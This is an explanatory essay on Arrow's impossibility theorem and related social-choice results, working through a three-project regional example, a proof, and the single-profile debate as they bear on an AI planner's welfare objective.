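# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the social welfare objective of an AI planner

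## What a planner's objective is and what makes it coherent

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences or interests into a judgment for the group as a whole. People had long noticed that majority voting can produce inconsistent group rankings, and in 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that the problem is general. This is the field's best-known result. When there are three or more options, no rule can turn everyone's rankings of them into one consistent ranking for society while also meeting a few conditions that each look modest. In 1970 the Indian economist Amartya Sen added a second impossibility result, showing that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of individual liberty.

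Both results matter to anyone who has to rank outcomes for a whole society. Welfare economists, who judge policies by how well people fare under them, call whoever does this ranking the planner. The planner may be a person, a ministry or a machine. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, describe the usual procedure, in which an actual or hypothetical planner specifies a social welfare function that scores policies by the welfare they produce, then looks for the feasible policy with the highest score.

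Machine planners already exist in simulation. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model set income-tax rates in seven brackets for a hundred simulated workers. The researchers chose the model's objective and wrote it into the prompt. The model was to increase the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income, so a gain in utility for someone on $20,000 counted five times as much as the same gain for someone on $100,000.

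Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, gave twenty language models of that year a looser job. Each model handed out tasks, one at a time, to twelve recipients (smaller language models of unequal ability), and after each round it saw how much output the group was getting for its costs and how evenly it had spread the work. The researchers scored the results by multiplying evenness by output. On that score a crude fixed rule, always pick whoever has had the fewest tasks, got 36.5. A rule that favored the most productive recipients got 31.2, and the best language model 30.1. On output alone the two fixed rules change places, with 122 for the productivity rule and 39 for the equal-shares rule. So the question of which allocator did best has no answer until somebody picks the score. (Shi and colleagues also conclude that most of the models lean strongly utilitarian,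 meaning that they put the group's total ahead of its distribution. That seems a generous reading. The models spread work less evenly than chance would, but none got above 70 on output either.)

### Three policies and three groups

In an invented example to illustrate the definitions, a region has money for exactly one project: a hospital (x), new schools (y) or a rail line (z). Retirees, parents and commuters each make up a third of the population, and for simplicity everyone within a group is alike. The numbers are the welfare of each member of a group under each policy.

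| Group | Hospital (x) | Schools (y) | Rail (z) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | 10 | 5 | 2 | x, y, z |
| Parents | 1 | 6 | 3 | y, z, x |
| Commuters | 6 | 4 | 8 | z, x, y |

A profile is a list with one entry per person (or here, per group). The last column is a profile of rankings, and the nine numbers are a profile of welfare numbers. Other profiles were possible, since the retirees might have wanted the rail line. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014), so three groups could produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles of rankings. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile of rankings and returns a ranking for society.

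Arrow called the options social states. In his strictest definition, a social state covers the goods each person has, the work each person does and all collective activity, including putting up statues of famous men. "Hospital" is therefore shorthand for everything that would be true of the region if the hospital went ahead.

Arrow required a ranking to be complete and transitive. For any two options, a complete ranking either places one above the other or ranks them as tied. If a planner ranks the hospital above the rail line but doesn't rank the schools, its ranking is incomplete, because leaving the schools unranked is different from ranking them as tied with another option. In a transitive ranking, if the hospital is at least as good as the schools, and the schools are at least as good as the rail line, then the hospital is at least as good as the rail line. A ranking with both properties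 is an ordering, and an ordering for society as a whole is a social ordering.

The rankings in the table carry less information than the numbers. Ordinal utility records only the order of a person's options, so any transformation that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. For example, the retirees' 10, 5 and 2 can be replaced with their squares, 100, 25 and 4. Cardinal utility also records how large the gaps are relative to each other. For the retirees, the step from schools to hospital (5 points) and the step from rail to schools (3 points) are in a ratio of 5 to 3. Squaring changes that ratio to 75 to 21. Only a change of unit and starting point, which has the form *aW* + *b* with *a* greater than zero, preserves it. Doubling the numbers and adding one, for example, gives 21, 11 and 5, with gaps of 10 and 6, which is still a ratio of 5 to 3.

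Health economists routinely use a cardinal scale, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which puts being dead at 0 and perfect health at 1. Manski and Mullahy cite the standard requirement that a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. An ordinal scale could not meet this requirement, because it ranks outcomes without measuring the differences between them.

A planner that adds up each column gets 17 for the hospital, 15 for the schools and 13 for the rail line, so it builds the hospital. A planner that looks only at the worst-off group finds a lowest score of 1 under the hospital, 4 under the schools and 2 under the rail line, so it builds the schools. Both make an interpersonal comparison of welfare, because they assume that a point for a parent means the same as a point for a retiree. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, so he let the planner see only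 the last column.

### Condorcet's cycle

The obvious way to decide the last column, a majority vote on each pair of options, produces a cycle. Retirees and commuters, who make up two thirds of the vote, prefer the hospital to the schools. Retirees and parents, also two thirds, prefer the schools to the rail line. A consistent ranking would therefore put the hospital above the rail line, but parents and commuters, another two thirds, prefer the rail line to the hospital.

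The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Each group's ranking is transitive and doesn't change, but the majority relation derived from the rankings is cyclic. The inconsistency comes entirely from combining them.

A planner that has to pick the best option can't use this result, because no option is best. Whatever the planner chooses, two thirds of the population would prefer one particular alternative. If the planner compares options two at a time and keeps the winner each time, it will reach an answer, but the answer depends on which options it compares first.

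| First comparison | Winner | Next opponent | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or schools | Hospital | Rail | Rail |
| Schools or rail | Schools | Hospital | Hospital |
| Rail or hospital | Rail | Schools | Schools |

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes determines the policy. This matters in practice because legislatures do vote on options in pairs. Arrow gave no vote counts, but he thought the phenomenon had appeared in the US Congress of his day, which was choosing between no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

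A program that works by gradual improvement does worse still. If it starts with the hospital and switches whenever a majority prefers something else, it moves to the rail line, then to the schools, then back to the hospital, and never stops. If each switch costs the region a little in cancelled contracts, a full cycle leaves everyone worse off, with a slightly smaller hospital than the original, even though two thirds of the population supported each switch.

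Arrow first defended the demand for a social ordering by arguing that society's choices should be rational in the way a person's are. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a society is not a person. Arrow later argued instead that the choice should not depend on the path to it, as the table of comparisons illustrates. This reason suits a planner better because it doesn't assume that society has a mind, but it supports a slightly weaker requirement than Arrow's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott worked out the idea in 1973 and found that strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. Suppose the hospital ties with the schools and the schools tie with the rail line, yet the hospital is strictly better than the rail line. These preferences are not an ordering, but a planner can still choose the hospital or the schools, since no option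 is strictly better than either. A maximizer cannot choose, however, if its strict preferences among the available options form a cycle.

A maximizer does not, however, need welfare to be measurable. As Arrow noted, a planner who always takes the highest available item on a list needs only the list. Scoring the options is one way to get such a list, and a ranking by score can never cycle. If the hospital scores higher than the schools and the schools higher than the rail line, the hospital scores higher than the rail line. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of methods for steering language models by human feedback, describes those methods as compressing many people's preferences into a single reward number. Any rewards such a method gave to the hospital, the schools and the rail line would form a consistent ranking, and that ranking would go against at least one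 of the two-thirds majorities. The majorities would still conflict, but something in the method would have settled the conflict, possibly without anyone noticing it.

If the three groups never report ties, a planner would run into a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or about 5.6 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the share of profiles that produce cycles rises with the number of people and the number of options, so cycles would be likely in a large electorate if every profile were equally probable. Real profiles are not equally probable, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

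That is more reassuring for elections than for a planner, because so much of welfare policy concerns who gets what. Suppose the region drops the three projects and divides $90 million among retirees, parents and commuters, and each group cares only about its own share. A split of $45 million for retirees, $45 million for parents and nothing for commuters loses to 60, 0 and 30, which retirees and commuters prefer. That split loses to 0, 40 and 50, which parents and commuters prefer. But retirees and parents prefer the original split to this one. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), uses the division of a cake to make the same point, and concludes that majority rule is especially prone to inconsistency in welfare economics. The example's assumption of complete selfishness is too strong, and people who also care about equity can agree on more. But a planner for a whole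 society can hardly count on avoiding every dispute over shares.

### Votes and judgments of welfare

A social ranking might be the outcome of a vote, a procedure that people take part in and whose result they have some reason to accept. Or it might be a judgment of how well people fare under each policy, which someone could make, rightly or wrongly, without holding a vote. Arrow's mathematics applies to both, and the two are easy to confuse.

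Sen gives two reasons why voting is the wrong tool for the judgment. First, a vote counts only the people who cast one. If the commuters stay at home, the rail line, which had beaten the hospital two to one, only ties with it, even though the commuters' interest in the rail line has not changed. Second, even with full turnout, ballots omit the most important information, which is how much each person gains or loses. Parents and commuters would each gain 2 points from the rail line, and retirees would lose 8. If those points are comparable, the majority's choice lowers total welfare by 4 points for every three people, one from each group. A planner who had only the ballots could not tell this case from one with the stakes reversed.

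An AI planner told to maximize general welfare has to judge which outcome is better for people overall. Tallying their preferences, however accurately, answers a different question. This difference also affects how much force Arrow's restrictions have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that relying on rankings alone is easier to justify when designing a voting method than when assessing welfare, because a ballot may not be able to collect richer information.

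An assessment of welfare has its own weakness, though, because somebody has to decide what goes into it, whereas voters supply the inputs to a vote. Arrow saw this difficulty already in choosing which preferences to count. He compared a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land with the same man's distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Most people would say that only the smoke is his business, but the formalism doesn't distinguish the two preferences, and Arrow held that excluding one of them is itself a value judgment.

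No aggregation rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, so a planner that aims at general welfare must give up at least one of his assumptions. Each way of doing so leads to a different kind of planner. Which assumption would an AI system have to give up to maximize general welfare?

The other question is who may decide that. The US Constitution uses the phrase "general Welfare" twice, but Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, finds no definition of it there, in Acts of Congress or in Supreme Court decisions. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1947 that society, rather than the economist, should supply the welfare function. In practice, Manski says, economists have had to conjecture one. In one version of their experiment, Karten and colleagues let the simulated workers vote on whether to keep the tax planner or replace it with a challenger, but not on the formula for welfare.

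## Arrow's theorem, condition by condition, with a proof

Anyone who has to give up one of Arrow's assumptions needs an exact list of them. The modern version of the theorem puts five conditions on an aggregation rule:

> If there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no aggregation rule satisfies all of universal domain, ordering, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship.

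With only two options, majority rule meets all five conditions, because a cycle needs at least three options. With only one person, the theorem would be true but trivial, since any rule that respects unanimous preferences would make that person a dictator.

The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i finds x strictly better. R and P without a subscript mean the same for society. The rule turns a profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) into R.

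| Condition | Formal statement | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule returns a result for every profile of complete and transitive rankings | Majority rule, reserved for an odd number of people whose preferences all fit one left-to-right line |
| Ordering | For every profile, R is complete and transitive | Majority rule on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | If x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y | An imposed ranking, the same for every profile |
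| Independence | If each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, society ranks x against y the same way in both | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person i such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y | Copying one fixed person's ranking |

For each of the five conditions, some rule violates that condition but satisfies the other four. None of the conditions therefore follows from the others, and a planner that drops any one of them can keep the rest.

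### What the conditions require of a planner

A planner that accepts universal domain has to fix its rule before it learns what people want. For the region choosing between a hospital, schools and a rail line, the rule must return an answer for all 2,197 profiles, including ones nobody expects. Arrow imposed the condition because a rule chosen without prior knowledge of people's tastes has to work for any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the condition concerns variety in people's preferences over a fixed set of options, so a rule for these three projects need not handle a fourth. The exception in the table applies when the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle among an odd number of such voters.

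Majority rule broke the ordering condition in the region's three-way cycle. Some lists leave this condition out because Arrow built it into his definition of a social welfare function, his name for an aggregation rule. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result*, for example, counts four conditions and mentions ordering, the fifth, in passing.

Weak Pareto requires the planner to rank one option above another if every person strictly prefers it. If even one person is indifferent between the two, the condition does not apply. Suppose a ministry always ranks the hospital first, the schools second and the rail line third, regardless of what people want. This rule gives a complete and transitive ranking for every profile of preferences, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because it ignores all preferences, and has no dictator. It violates only weak Pareto, because it ranks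 the hospital above the schools even when everyone strictly prefers the schools.

Arrow thought weak Pareto "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But two men, for example, may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and it is hard to see why a planner should defer to an agreement that rests on two incompatible mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example depends on uncertainty about the outcome. Weak Pareto is easier to accept when the options are fully described outcomes, as Arrow's social states are.

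Independence requires the planner to compare two options using only how each person ranks those two against each other. The Borda count violates this condition. It gives each option points for its place in each ranking, such as 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last when there are three options. Counting one ballot per group, every project in the region's original profile gets 3 points, so all three tie. Now suppose the parents move the rail line above the schools, while still putting the hospital last. The rail line rises to 4 points and the schools drop to 2. The hospital, still on 3, now ranks above the schools, although nobody has changed how they rank the hospital against the schools.

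Arrow's own illustration of independence of irrelevant alternatives has caused some confusion. He imagined a candidate who dies after the ballots are in, and argued that the result should come from crossing the dead candidate's name off every list. In this example the options change while the preferences stay the same, whereas the condition holds the options fixed and compares profiles with different preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the example misses its mark, and that surprisingly little has been written since to justify the condition.

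Non-dictatorship requires that no one be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become society's. Other people can still settle the pairs on which the dictator is indifferent. This definition does not require the person to have any power over the outcome. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whichever colleague sits closest. Zelig is always in the majority, so majority voting makes him a dictator even though he only follows others. Universal domain excludes this kind of case by admitting profiles in which everyone else disagrees with Zelig. Someone whose strict preferences prevail even in those profiles is closer to a dictator in the ordinary sense.

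### Decisive groups

Most published proofs take the same two steps, according to the economist Cato. The proof below follows Starr and Moon's lecture notes, *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2010), with a small change to allow for ties. It starts from a rule that meets universal domain, ordering, weak Pareto and independence, and shows that it must have a dictator.

The proof relies mainly on two definitions. A group is decisive for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members strictly prefer x to y, whatever everybody else prefers. A group is almost decisive for x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y and everybody else strictly prefers y to x. Every decisive group is also almost decisive, because the first definition covers the case where everybody else disagrees. Under majority rule, for example, the retirees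 and parents together are decisive for every pair, because they make up two thirds of the region.

### Winning one pair means winning every pair

Suppose the retirees are almost decisive for just one pair, the hospital over the schools. The same argument applies to any group.

1. By universal domain, the rule must handle the following profile. The retirees rank the hospital first, the schools second and the rail line third. Everybody else puts the schools above both of the other projects, and may rank the hospital and the rail line in either order or as tied.
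2. Everybody else opposes the retirees on the hospital and the schools. The retirees are almost decisive for that pair, so society ranks the hospital above the schools.
3. Everyone prefers the schools to the rail line. By weak Pareto, society does too.
4. By ordering, society ranks the hospital above the rail line.
5. By independence, that last result can depend only on how people rank the hospital against the rail line. The retirees preferred the hospital, the others were free to think anything, and the hospital came out ahead regardless. So the retirees are decisive for the hospital over the rail line.

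The retirees began with a say over one pair, and only against unanimous opposition. They now have an unconditional say over a different pair.

A similar argument replaces the winning option instead of the losing one. Let the retirees rank the rail line first, the hospital second and the schools third. Let everybody else rank both the rail line and the schools above the hospital, with the rail line and the schools in either order. Weak Pareto puts the rail line above the hospital, the retirees' starting power puts the hospital above the schools, and ordering then puts the rail line above the schools. By independence again, the retirees are decisive for the rail line over the schools.

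Alternating the two moves covers every pair in both directions:

- hospital over schools (the starting point)
- hospital over rail
- schools over rail
- schools over hospital
- rail over hospital
- rail over schools
- hospital over schools again, now with full decisiveness

A fourth or fifth option can enter in the same way as the third. *Arrow's impossibility result* describes this as contagion, and Sen calls it field expansion.

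This step is surprising because no single condition requires the planner to treat all pairs alike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a planner might favor a transfer from Peter to Paul when Peter is rich and Paul is poor, but oppose it when their positions are reversed. In both cases Paul wants the money and Peter wants to keep it. Independence alone would let the planner judge the cases differently, since they involve different pairs of social states, but the conditions together do not. If Peter and Paul are the whole population, a planner that sides with Paul over one transfer makes him almost decisive for that pair, and therefore decisive for every pair, including those in which he is rich and Peter is starving.

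### A decisive group always contains a smaller one

By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive for every pair. The second half of the proof cuts that group down.

Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, however you like. Say the group consists of the retirees and the parents, with the commuters outside it. By universal domain, the rule has to handle the profile that gave majority rule its cycle:

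| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees (inside the group) | Hospital | Schools | Rail |
| Parents (inside the group) | Schools | Rail | Hospital |
| Commuters (everybody outside) | Rail | Hospital | Schools |

1. The retirees and parents both prefer the schools to the rail line. Together they are decisive, so society ranks the schools above the rail line.
2. By ordering, society must compare the hospital with the rail line. Either it ranks the hospital higher, or it ranks the rail line at least as high.
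3. Suppose it ranks the hospital higher. Only the retirees prefer the hospital to the rail line, and everybody else has the opposite preference. By independence, society would rank the pair this way in every profile with the same division of opinion, so the retirees are almost decisive for the hospital over the rail line. By the spreading argument, they are decisive for every pair.
4. Suppose instead that it ranks the rail line at least as high as the hospital. The schools are above the rail line, so by ordering they are above the hospital as well. Only the parents prefer the schools to the hospital. By independence the parents are almost decisive for that pair, and by the spreading argument they are decisive for every pair.

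In either case, one part of the group is decisive on its own. The first time we divide the group, it is the whole population, so nobody is outside it to play the commuters' role, but the argument still holds without them.

Now repeat the cut on the smaller group. A region of a million people needs at most 999,999 cuts before a single person is left, and that person is decisive for every pair. Non-dictatorship enters only at this point, where it contradicts the result and completes the proof. (The theorem needs a finite population because with infinitely many people the cutting might never get down to one.)

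The proof doesn't reveal who the dictator is, but a newer one, which the textbook chapter traces to John Geanakoplos, does. It starts with a profile in which everyone ranks option a first and option b last, so society ranks a above b. It then goes down a list of the population, moving b to the top of one person's ranking at a time. By the end everyone ranks b first, so society must have switched to ranking b above a. The person whose change makes society switch turns out to be the dictator, and it is the same person whatever the order of the list.

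The proof fails at a different step for each exception in the table of conditions. With the ministry's imposed ranking, it can't start, because the whole population isn't decisive for the schools over the hospital. With the Borda count, the result for one profile doesn't carry over to others, so the proof can't extend a group's power from one pair of projects to another. If preferences must fit a line, the three-row profile can't arise, because it has each project coming last for somebody, and the middle option on a line is never anyone's last choice of three. With majority rule, the proof works until the fourth step of the shrinking argument. Majority rule ranks the schools above the rail line and the rail line above the hospital, but then ranks the hospital above the schools. This violates ordering, which is how majority rule avoids giving the parents a dictatorship.

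### Arrow's original statement

The 1950 paper has a different list of conditions. Arrow asked only that the rule work for a sufficiently wide range of "admissible" profiles, those consistent with what is already known about people's preferences. In place of weak Pareto he had two conditions. Positive association requires that if x beats y, and x then rises or holds its place in everyone's ranking while nothing else changes, x still beats y. Non-imposition, which he also called citizens' sovereignty, rules out any pair whose social ranking people could never reverse, even unanimously. He derived respect for unanimity from these two conditions and independence.

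Arrow named his result the Possibility Theorem. It states that if people are free to rank at least three options in any way, every rule that satisfies positive association and independence and always produces an ordering is either imposed or dictatorial. He inferred that no voting method, however complicated, could remove the paradox of voting, and that the market did not produce a rational social choice either. His 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, developed the argument at length and presented the conditions as value judgments, which people could question. The second edition, published in 1963, restated the conditions in nearly their modern form.

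The 1950 proof covers two people and three options. Arrow first showed, by a spreading argument like the one above, that if society ever sides with one person when the two disagree about a pair of options, that person is a dictator. Since dictators are ruled out, society must treat every disagreement as a tie. Suppose Peter ranks the hospital first, the schools second and the rail line third, while Paul ranks the rail line first, the hospital second and the schools third. Both prefer the hospital to the schools, so society does too. They disagree about how the rail line compares with each of the other two, so society ranks it equal to both. But then the hospital and the schools must also tie, which contradicts society's preference for the hospital.

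Arrow was wrong to add that the result would hold for more options as a matter of course. Julian Blau published a counterexample in 1957, which Eichinger (2009) describes in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, a set of slides on Arrow's paper. There are four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of them called Glutton. Everyone may rank a, b and c in any way but must put d either first or last, and Glutton always puts d at the opposite end from everyone else. The rule ranks a, b and c as Glutton does and puts d where the others put it. It always produces an ordering and meets the remaining conditions, and Glutton is not a dictator because he never gets his way on d.

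Universal domain repairs the theorem by admitting the profiles that Blau's example leaves out. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but thought the repair relied on much stronger assumptions than Arrow's, and set out to show that the original error was less serious than it looked. The counterexample is no comfort to a planner, because Glutton dictates the whole ranking except the place of d.

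### A cycle for some profile

Arrow wrote of majority voting that "the paradox need not occur", and his theorem likewise shows only that any rule meeting the other four conditions fails to turn at least one profile into an ordering. Different rules can fail on different profiles, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often they fail. Majority rule produces a cycle for only a small share of the region's tie-free profiles, and if all three groups had the same ranking, it would produce that ranking.

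The usual proof of Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule produces an ordering and derives a dictator, so it doesn't directly show what goes wrong when a rule meets the other conditions without a dictator. People often describe the theorem as a generalization of Condorcet's paradox, but the connection is loose when the theorem is stated this way. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, made it exact. They assumed universal domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, required the rule to compare every pair of options, and proved that some profile must produce a cycle. They credit Massimo D'Antoni with the same result for the case without ties.

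Running the shrinking argument in reverse shows where the cycle comes from. Suppose the retirees and parents together can carry the schools over the rail line, but neither group can carry any pair alone against everybody else. In the three-row table's profile, society then ranks the schools above the rail line. It can't rank the hospital above the rail line, since the retirees would then have carried that pair alone, so the rail line is at least as good as the hospital. Nor can it rank the schools above the hospital, since the parents would then have carried that pair alone, so the hospital is at least as good as the schools. This gives a cycle from hospital to schools to rail line and back to hospital, with at least one strict step. Livson and Prokopenko look for a smallest winning group and split it in this way. If that group is one person, then either that person is a dictator or the spreading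 argument fails somewhere, which also produces a cycle. Condorcet's profile therefore causes problems for many rules besides majority rule.

They also proved the stronger result that some profile produces a cycle through all the options, however many there are. Suppose the region adds a park to its list of projects, and the groups rank the four as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
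|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Hospital | Schools | Park | Rail |
| Parents | Schools | Park | Rail | Hospital |
| Commuters | Rail | Hospital | Park | Schools |

Two-thirds majorities prefer the hospital to the schools, the schools to the park, the park to the rail line and the rail line to the hospital, so every project loses to some other. If everyone had ranked the park first, majority rule would still have cycled among the other three, but the park would have beaten each of them and the planner could have built it.

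The stronger result adds less than it may seem to for a planner looking for the best option, because a strict cycle among three options can already leave it nothing to choose. If everyone ranks those three above all the others, weak Pareto keeps them on top and independence preserves the cycle, so no option is best. Livson and Prokopenko also write that a cycle through all the options "precludes any global ranking information", which seems too strong. In the example with the park, five of the six majorities fit the ranking hospital, schools, park, rail, and only the majority preference for the rail line over the hospital goes against it.

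Livson and Prokopenko count a loop as a cycle even if only one of its steps is strict and the rest are ties, and some rules produce only cycles that contain ties. One is the Pareto extension rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which ranks one option above another only when everyone strictly prefers it and treats all other pairs as tied. Suppose everyone in the original region prefers the hospital to the rail line, but people disagree about how the schools compare with either. The rule puts the hospital above the rail line and ties the schools with both. This counts as a cycle through all three options, but only the ties fail to be transitive, and Plott found that a planner can still choose in that case.

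## Whether the theorem binds a planner who faces one actual population

Arrow's proof carries results from one profile over to others, but the region's residents have only one actual set of preferences. Three economists from an older tradition of welfare economics, Ian Little, Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, denied that the theorem applied to their subject. Their objection runs as follows:

1. A planner ranks social states for the people who exist, with the preferences they actually have.
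2. Those preferences make up a single profile.
3. Independence links the social rankings for different profiles. With only one profile there is nothing to link, so the condition rules nothing out.
4. Arrow's proof uses independence to spread a group's power from one pair of options to the next. Without it, the proof stops.
5. So the theorem doesn't prevent the planner from having a social ordering that respects unanimity and has no dictator.

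Little defended the third step in 1952. He wrote that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and we need not demand that the change in the order correspond to the change in the world (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Samuelson's 1967 version used 2,197 profiles, the same number as in the region's example. He wrote that a welfare function needs only one of them: "It could be any one, but it is only one" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2005, *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*).

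In the region, for example, the groups do not all agree on how to rank any two projects, so weak Pareto rules out none of the 13 possible rankings and the planner may adopt any of them. Only three match a group's own ranking, so the other ten have no dictator.

The two planners that used the region's welfare numbers each picked one of those three. The planner that added up the numbers ranked the hospital first, then schools, then rail, as the retirees did. The planner that looked at the worst-off group ranked schools first, then rail, then the hospital, as the parents did. Every retiree technically meets the definition of a dictator under the planner that adds, although it gave retirees no extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Aanund Hylland's remark that nothing need be wrong in such a case, since someone may just turn out to be on the winning side every time. Non-dictatorship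 is a much more reasonable demand across many profiles than within one.

### The Bergson-Samuelson welfare function

Economists who doubted that they could compare people's welfare had settled for a weaker definition of the best outcome, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. All three of the region's projects pass that test. As Arrow noted in 1950, Bergson and Samuelson had already argued that the test was no guide to policy. They wanted a complete ranking of social states. A Bergson-Samuelson welfare function, which Bergson introduced in 1938 and Samuelson made famous in 1947, gives each social state *x* a number *E*(*x*), with higher numbers for better states, and only the order of the numbers matters.

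Arrow's use of the same name for his aggregation rule helped to confuse the dispute.

| | Bergson-Samuelson function | Arrow's aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One social state | A profile of rankings |
| Output | A number for that state | A ranking of all the states |
| If preferences change | A new function, which need not resemble the old one | The same rule returns a new ranking, and independence ties it to the old one |

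Bergson and Samuelson usually added a Pareto principle. If a change leaves everybody exactly as well off by their own lights, *E* stays the same, and if somebody gains and nobody loses, *E* rises. The function then takes the form

*E*(*x*) = *W*(*U*₁(*x*), …, *U*ₙ(*x*)),

where *U*ᵢ is any set of numbers that puts the states in person *i*'s order, and *W* combines them.

The numbers in this formula are only ordinal, not amounts of welfare to be added up, so *W* has to change whenever they do. Squaring the commuters' 6, 4 and 8 gives 36, 16 and 64, which leaves their ranking the same. If the region's planner goes on adding, the totals become 47 for the hospital, 27 for the schools and 69 for the rail line, so it switches from the hospital to the rail line even though nobody's ranking has changed. If it takes the square root of the commuters' number before adding, it gets 17, 15 and 13 again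 and builds the hospital. Bergson and Samuelson required the planner to make that kind of correction.

Neither of them gave an example of such a function that could rank every way of dividing up goods without comparing welfare or favoring one person until 1977, when Samuelson sketched one. Fleurbaey and Mongin work out a similar function in full. Suppose Peter and Paul share 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine. Peter has 8 loaves and 2 bottles, and would be just as happy with 4 of each, which is 40 percent of the stock. Paul has 2 loaves and 8 bottles. Because he is fond of wine, he would need 6 of each, or 60 percent, to be just as happy. The function scores an allocation by the lowest of these percentages, so this one scores 40. If Paul gives Peter a bottle, Peter's figure might rise to 49 and Paul's fall to 54, which would raise the score to 49.

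The function needs only each man's own preferences, and it would give the same result if they swapped names. It compares Peter with Paul in terms of bread and wine rather than welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin think this explains how Bergson and Samuelson could insist both that ordinal preferences were enough and that judgments between people were unavoidable. The standard may still be unfair, because it makes no allowance for Paul if he is ill and needs twice as much as Peter to be equally comfortable.

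### An impossibility for a single profile

Samuelson's argument prompted other economists to look for an impossibility that needed only one profile. Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, found one, and so, independently, did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng in the same year. Robert Pollak gave the result its neatest form in 1979. It keeps the social ordering and weak Pareto, and adds two conditions:

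- **Variety.** For every way in which people could rank three abstract options, the profile contains three actual options that they rank in that way.
- **Neutrality.** If each person ranks x against y the same way as z against w, society ranks x against y the same way as z against w.

Under these conditions, some person's strict preferences always become society's.

The region's three projects can't provide the variety, because with three people all 2,197 patterns would have to appear among the options. A planner that divides many goods has far more options, and Fleurbaey and Mongin report that versions of the theorem hold in that setting too. The theorem replaces Arrow's imaginary preferences with many actual alternatives. That much variety also makes it harder to dismiss a dictator as someone who happened to be on the winning side.

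Samuelson drew a diagram that shows how the theorem works for two people. The same argument needs only four states. The numbers here show only how each person ranks the states.

| State | Peter | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 |
| b | 7 | 3 |
| c | 6 | 2 |
| d | 3 | 7 |

1. Peter prefers both b and c to a, and Paul prefers a to both. By neutrality, society must rank b against a the same way as c against a.
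2. Society can't tie them both with a, because b and c would then tie with each other, and both men prefer b to c. So b and c are either both above a or both below it.
3. Suppose they are above it. Peter prefers a to d and Paul prefers d to a, which is the same division of opinion. By neutrality, society ranks a above d.
4. Every other disagreement between the two men fits the same pattern, so Peter wins them all. If b and c had been below a, Paul would have won them all.

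The single-profile theorems rely almost entirely on neutrality, which turns one decision in Peter's favor into a decision in his favor everywhere. The spreading argument in Arrow's proof gradually reaches much the same result, and Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that its conclusion is a kind of neutrality. But Arrow derived it from conditions that look harmless, while the single-profile theorems assume it from the start.

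### Samuelson's chocolates

Samuelson answered Kemp and Ng in 1977 by asking what neutrality would mean for a planner dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose Person 1 has all of them, and the planner thinks it would be better to give one to Person 2. Person 2 favors that transfer and Person 1 opposes it. They would have the same preferences about a transfer of all 100, so neutrality requires the planner to think it better for Person 2 to have everything than for Person 1 to. Samuelson wrote, "One need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement."

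The economist David Mayston had made the point in 1974 with higher stakes. In one state the first person starves, in another the second person starves, and in a third both eat well but each has £1 less than when the other starves. Suppose the planner prefers the third state to the one in which the second person starves. The second person shares this preference, but the first, who would lose £1, does not. Neutrality then requires the planner to let the first person starve so that the second can have an extra £1.

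Neutrality is not obviously right for votes either. Pollak pointed out that if some jurors can choose the foreman over the objections of the rest, neutrality would let the same jurors convict the defendant even if the rest object.

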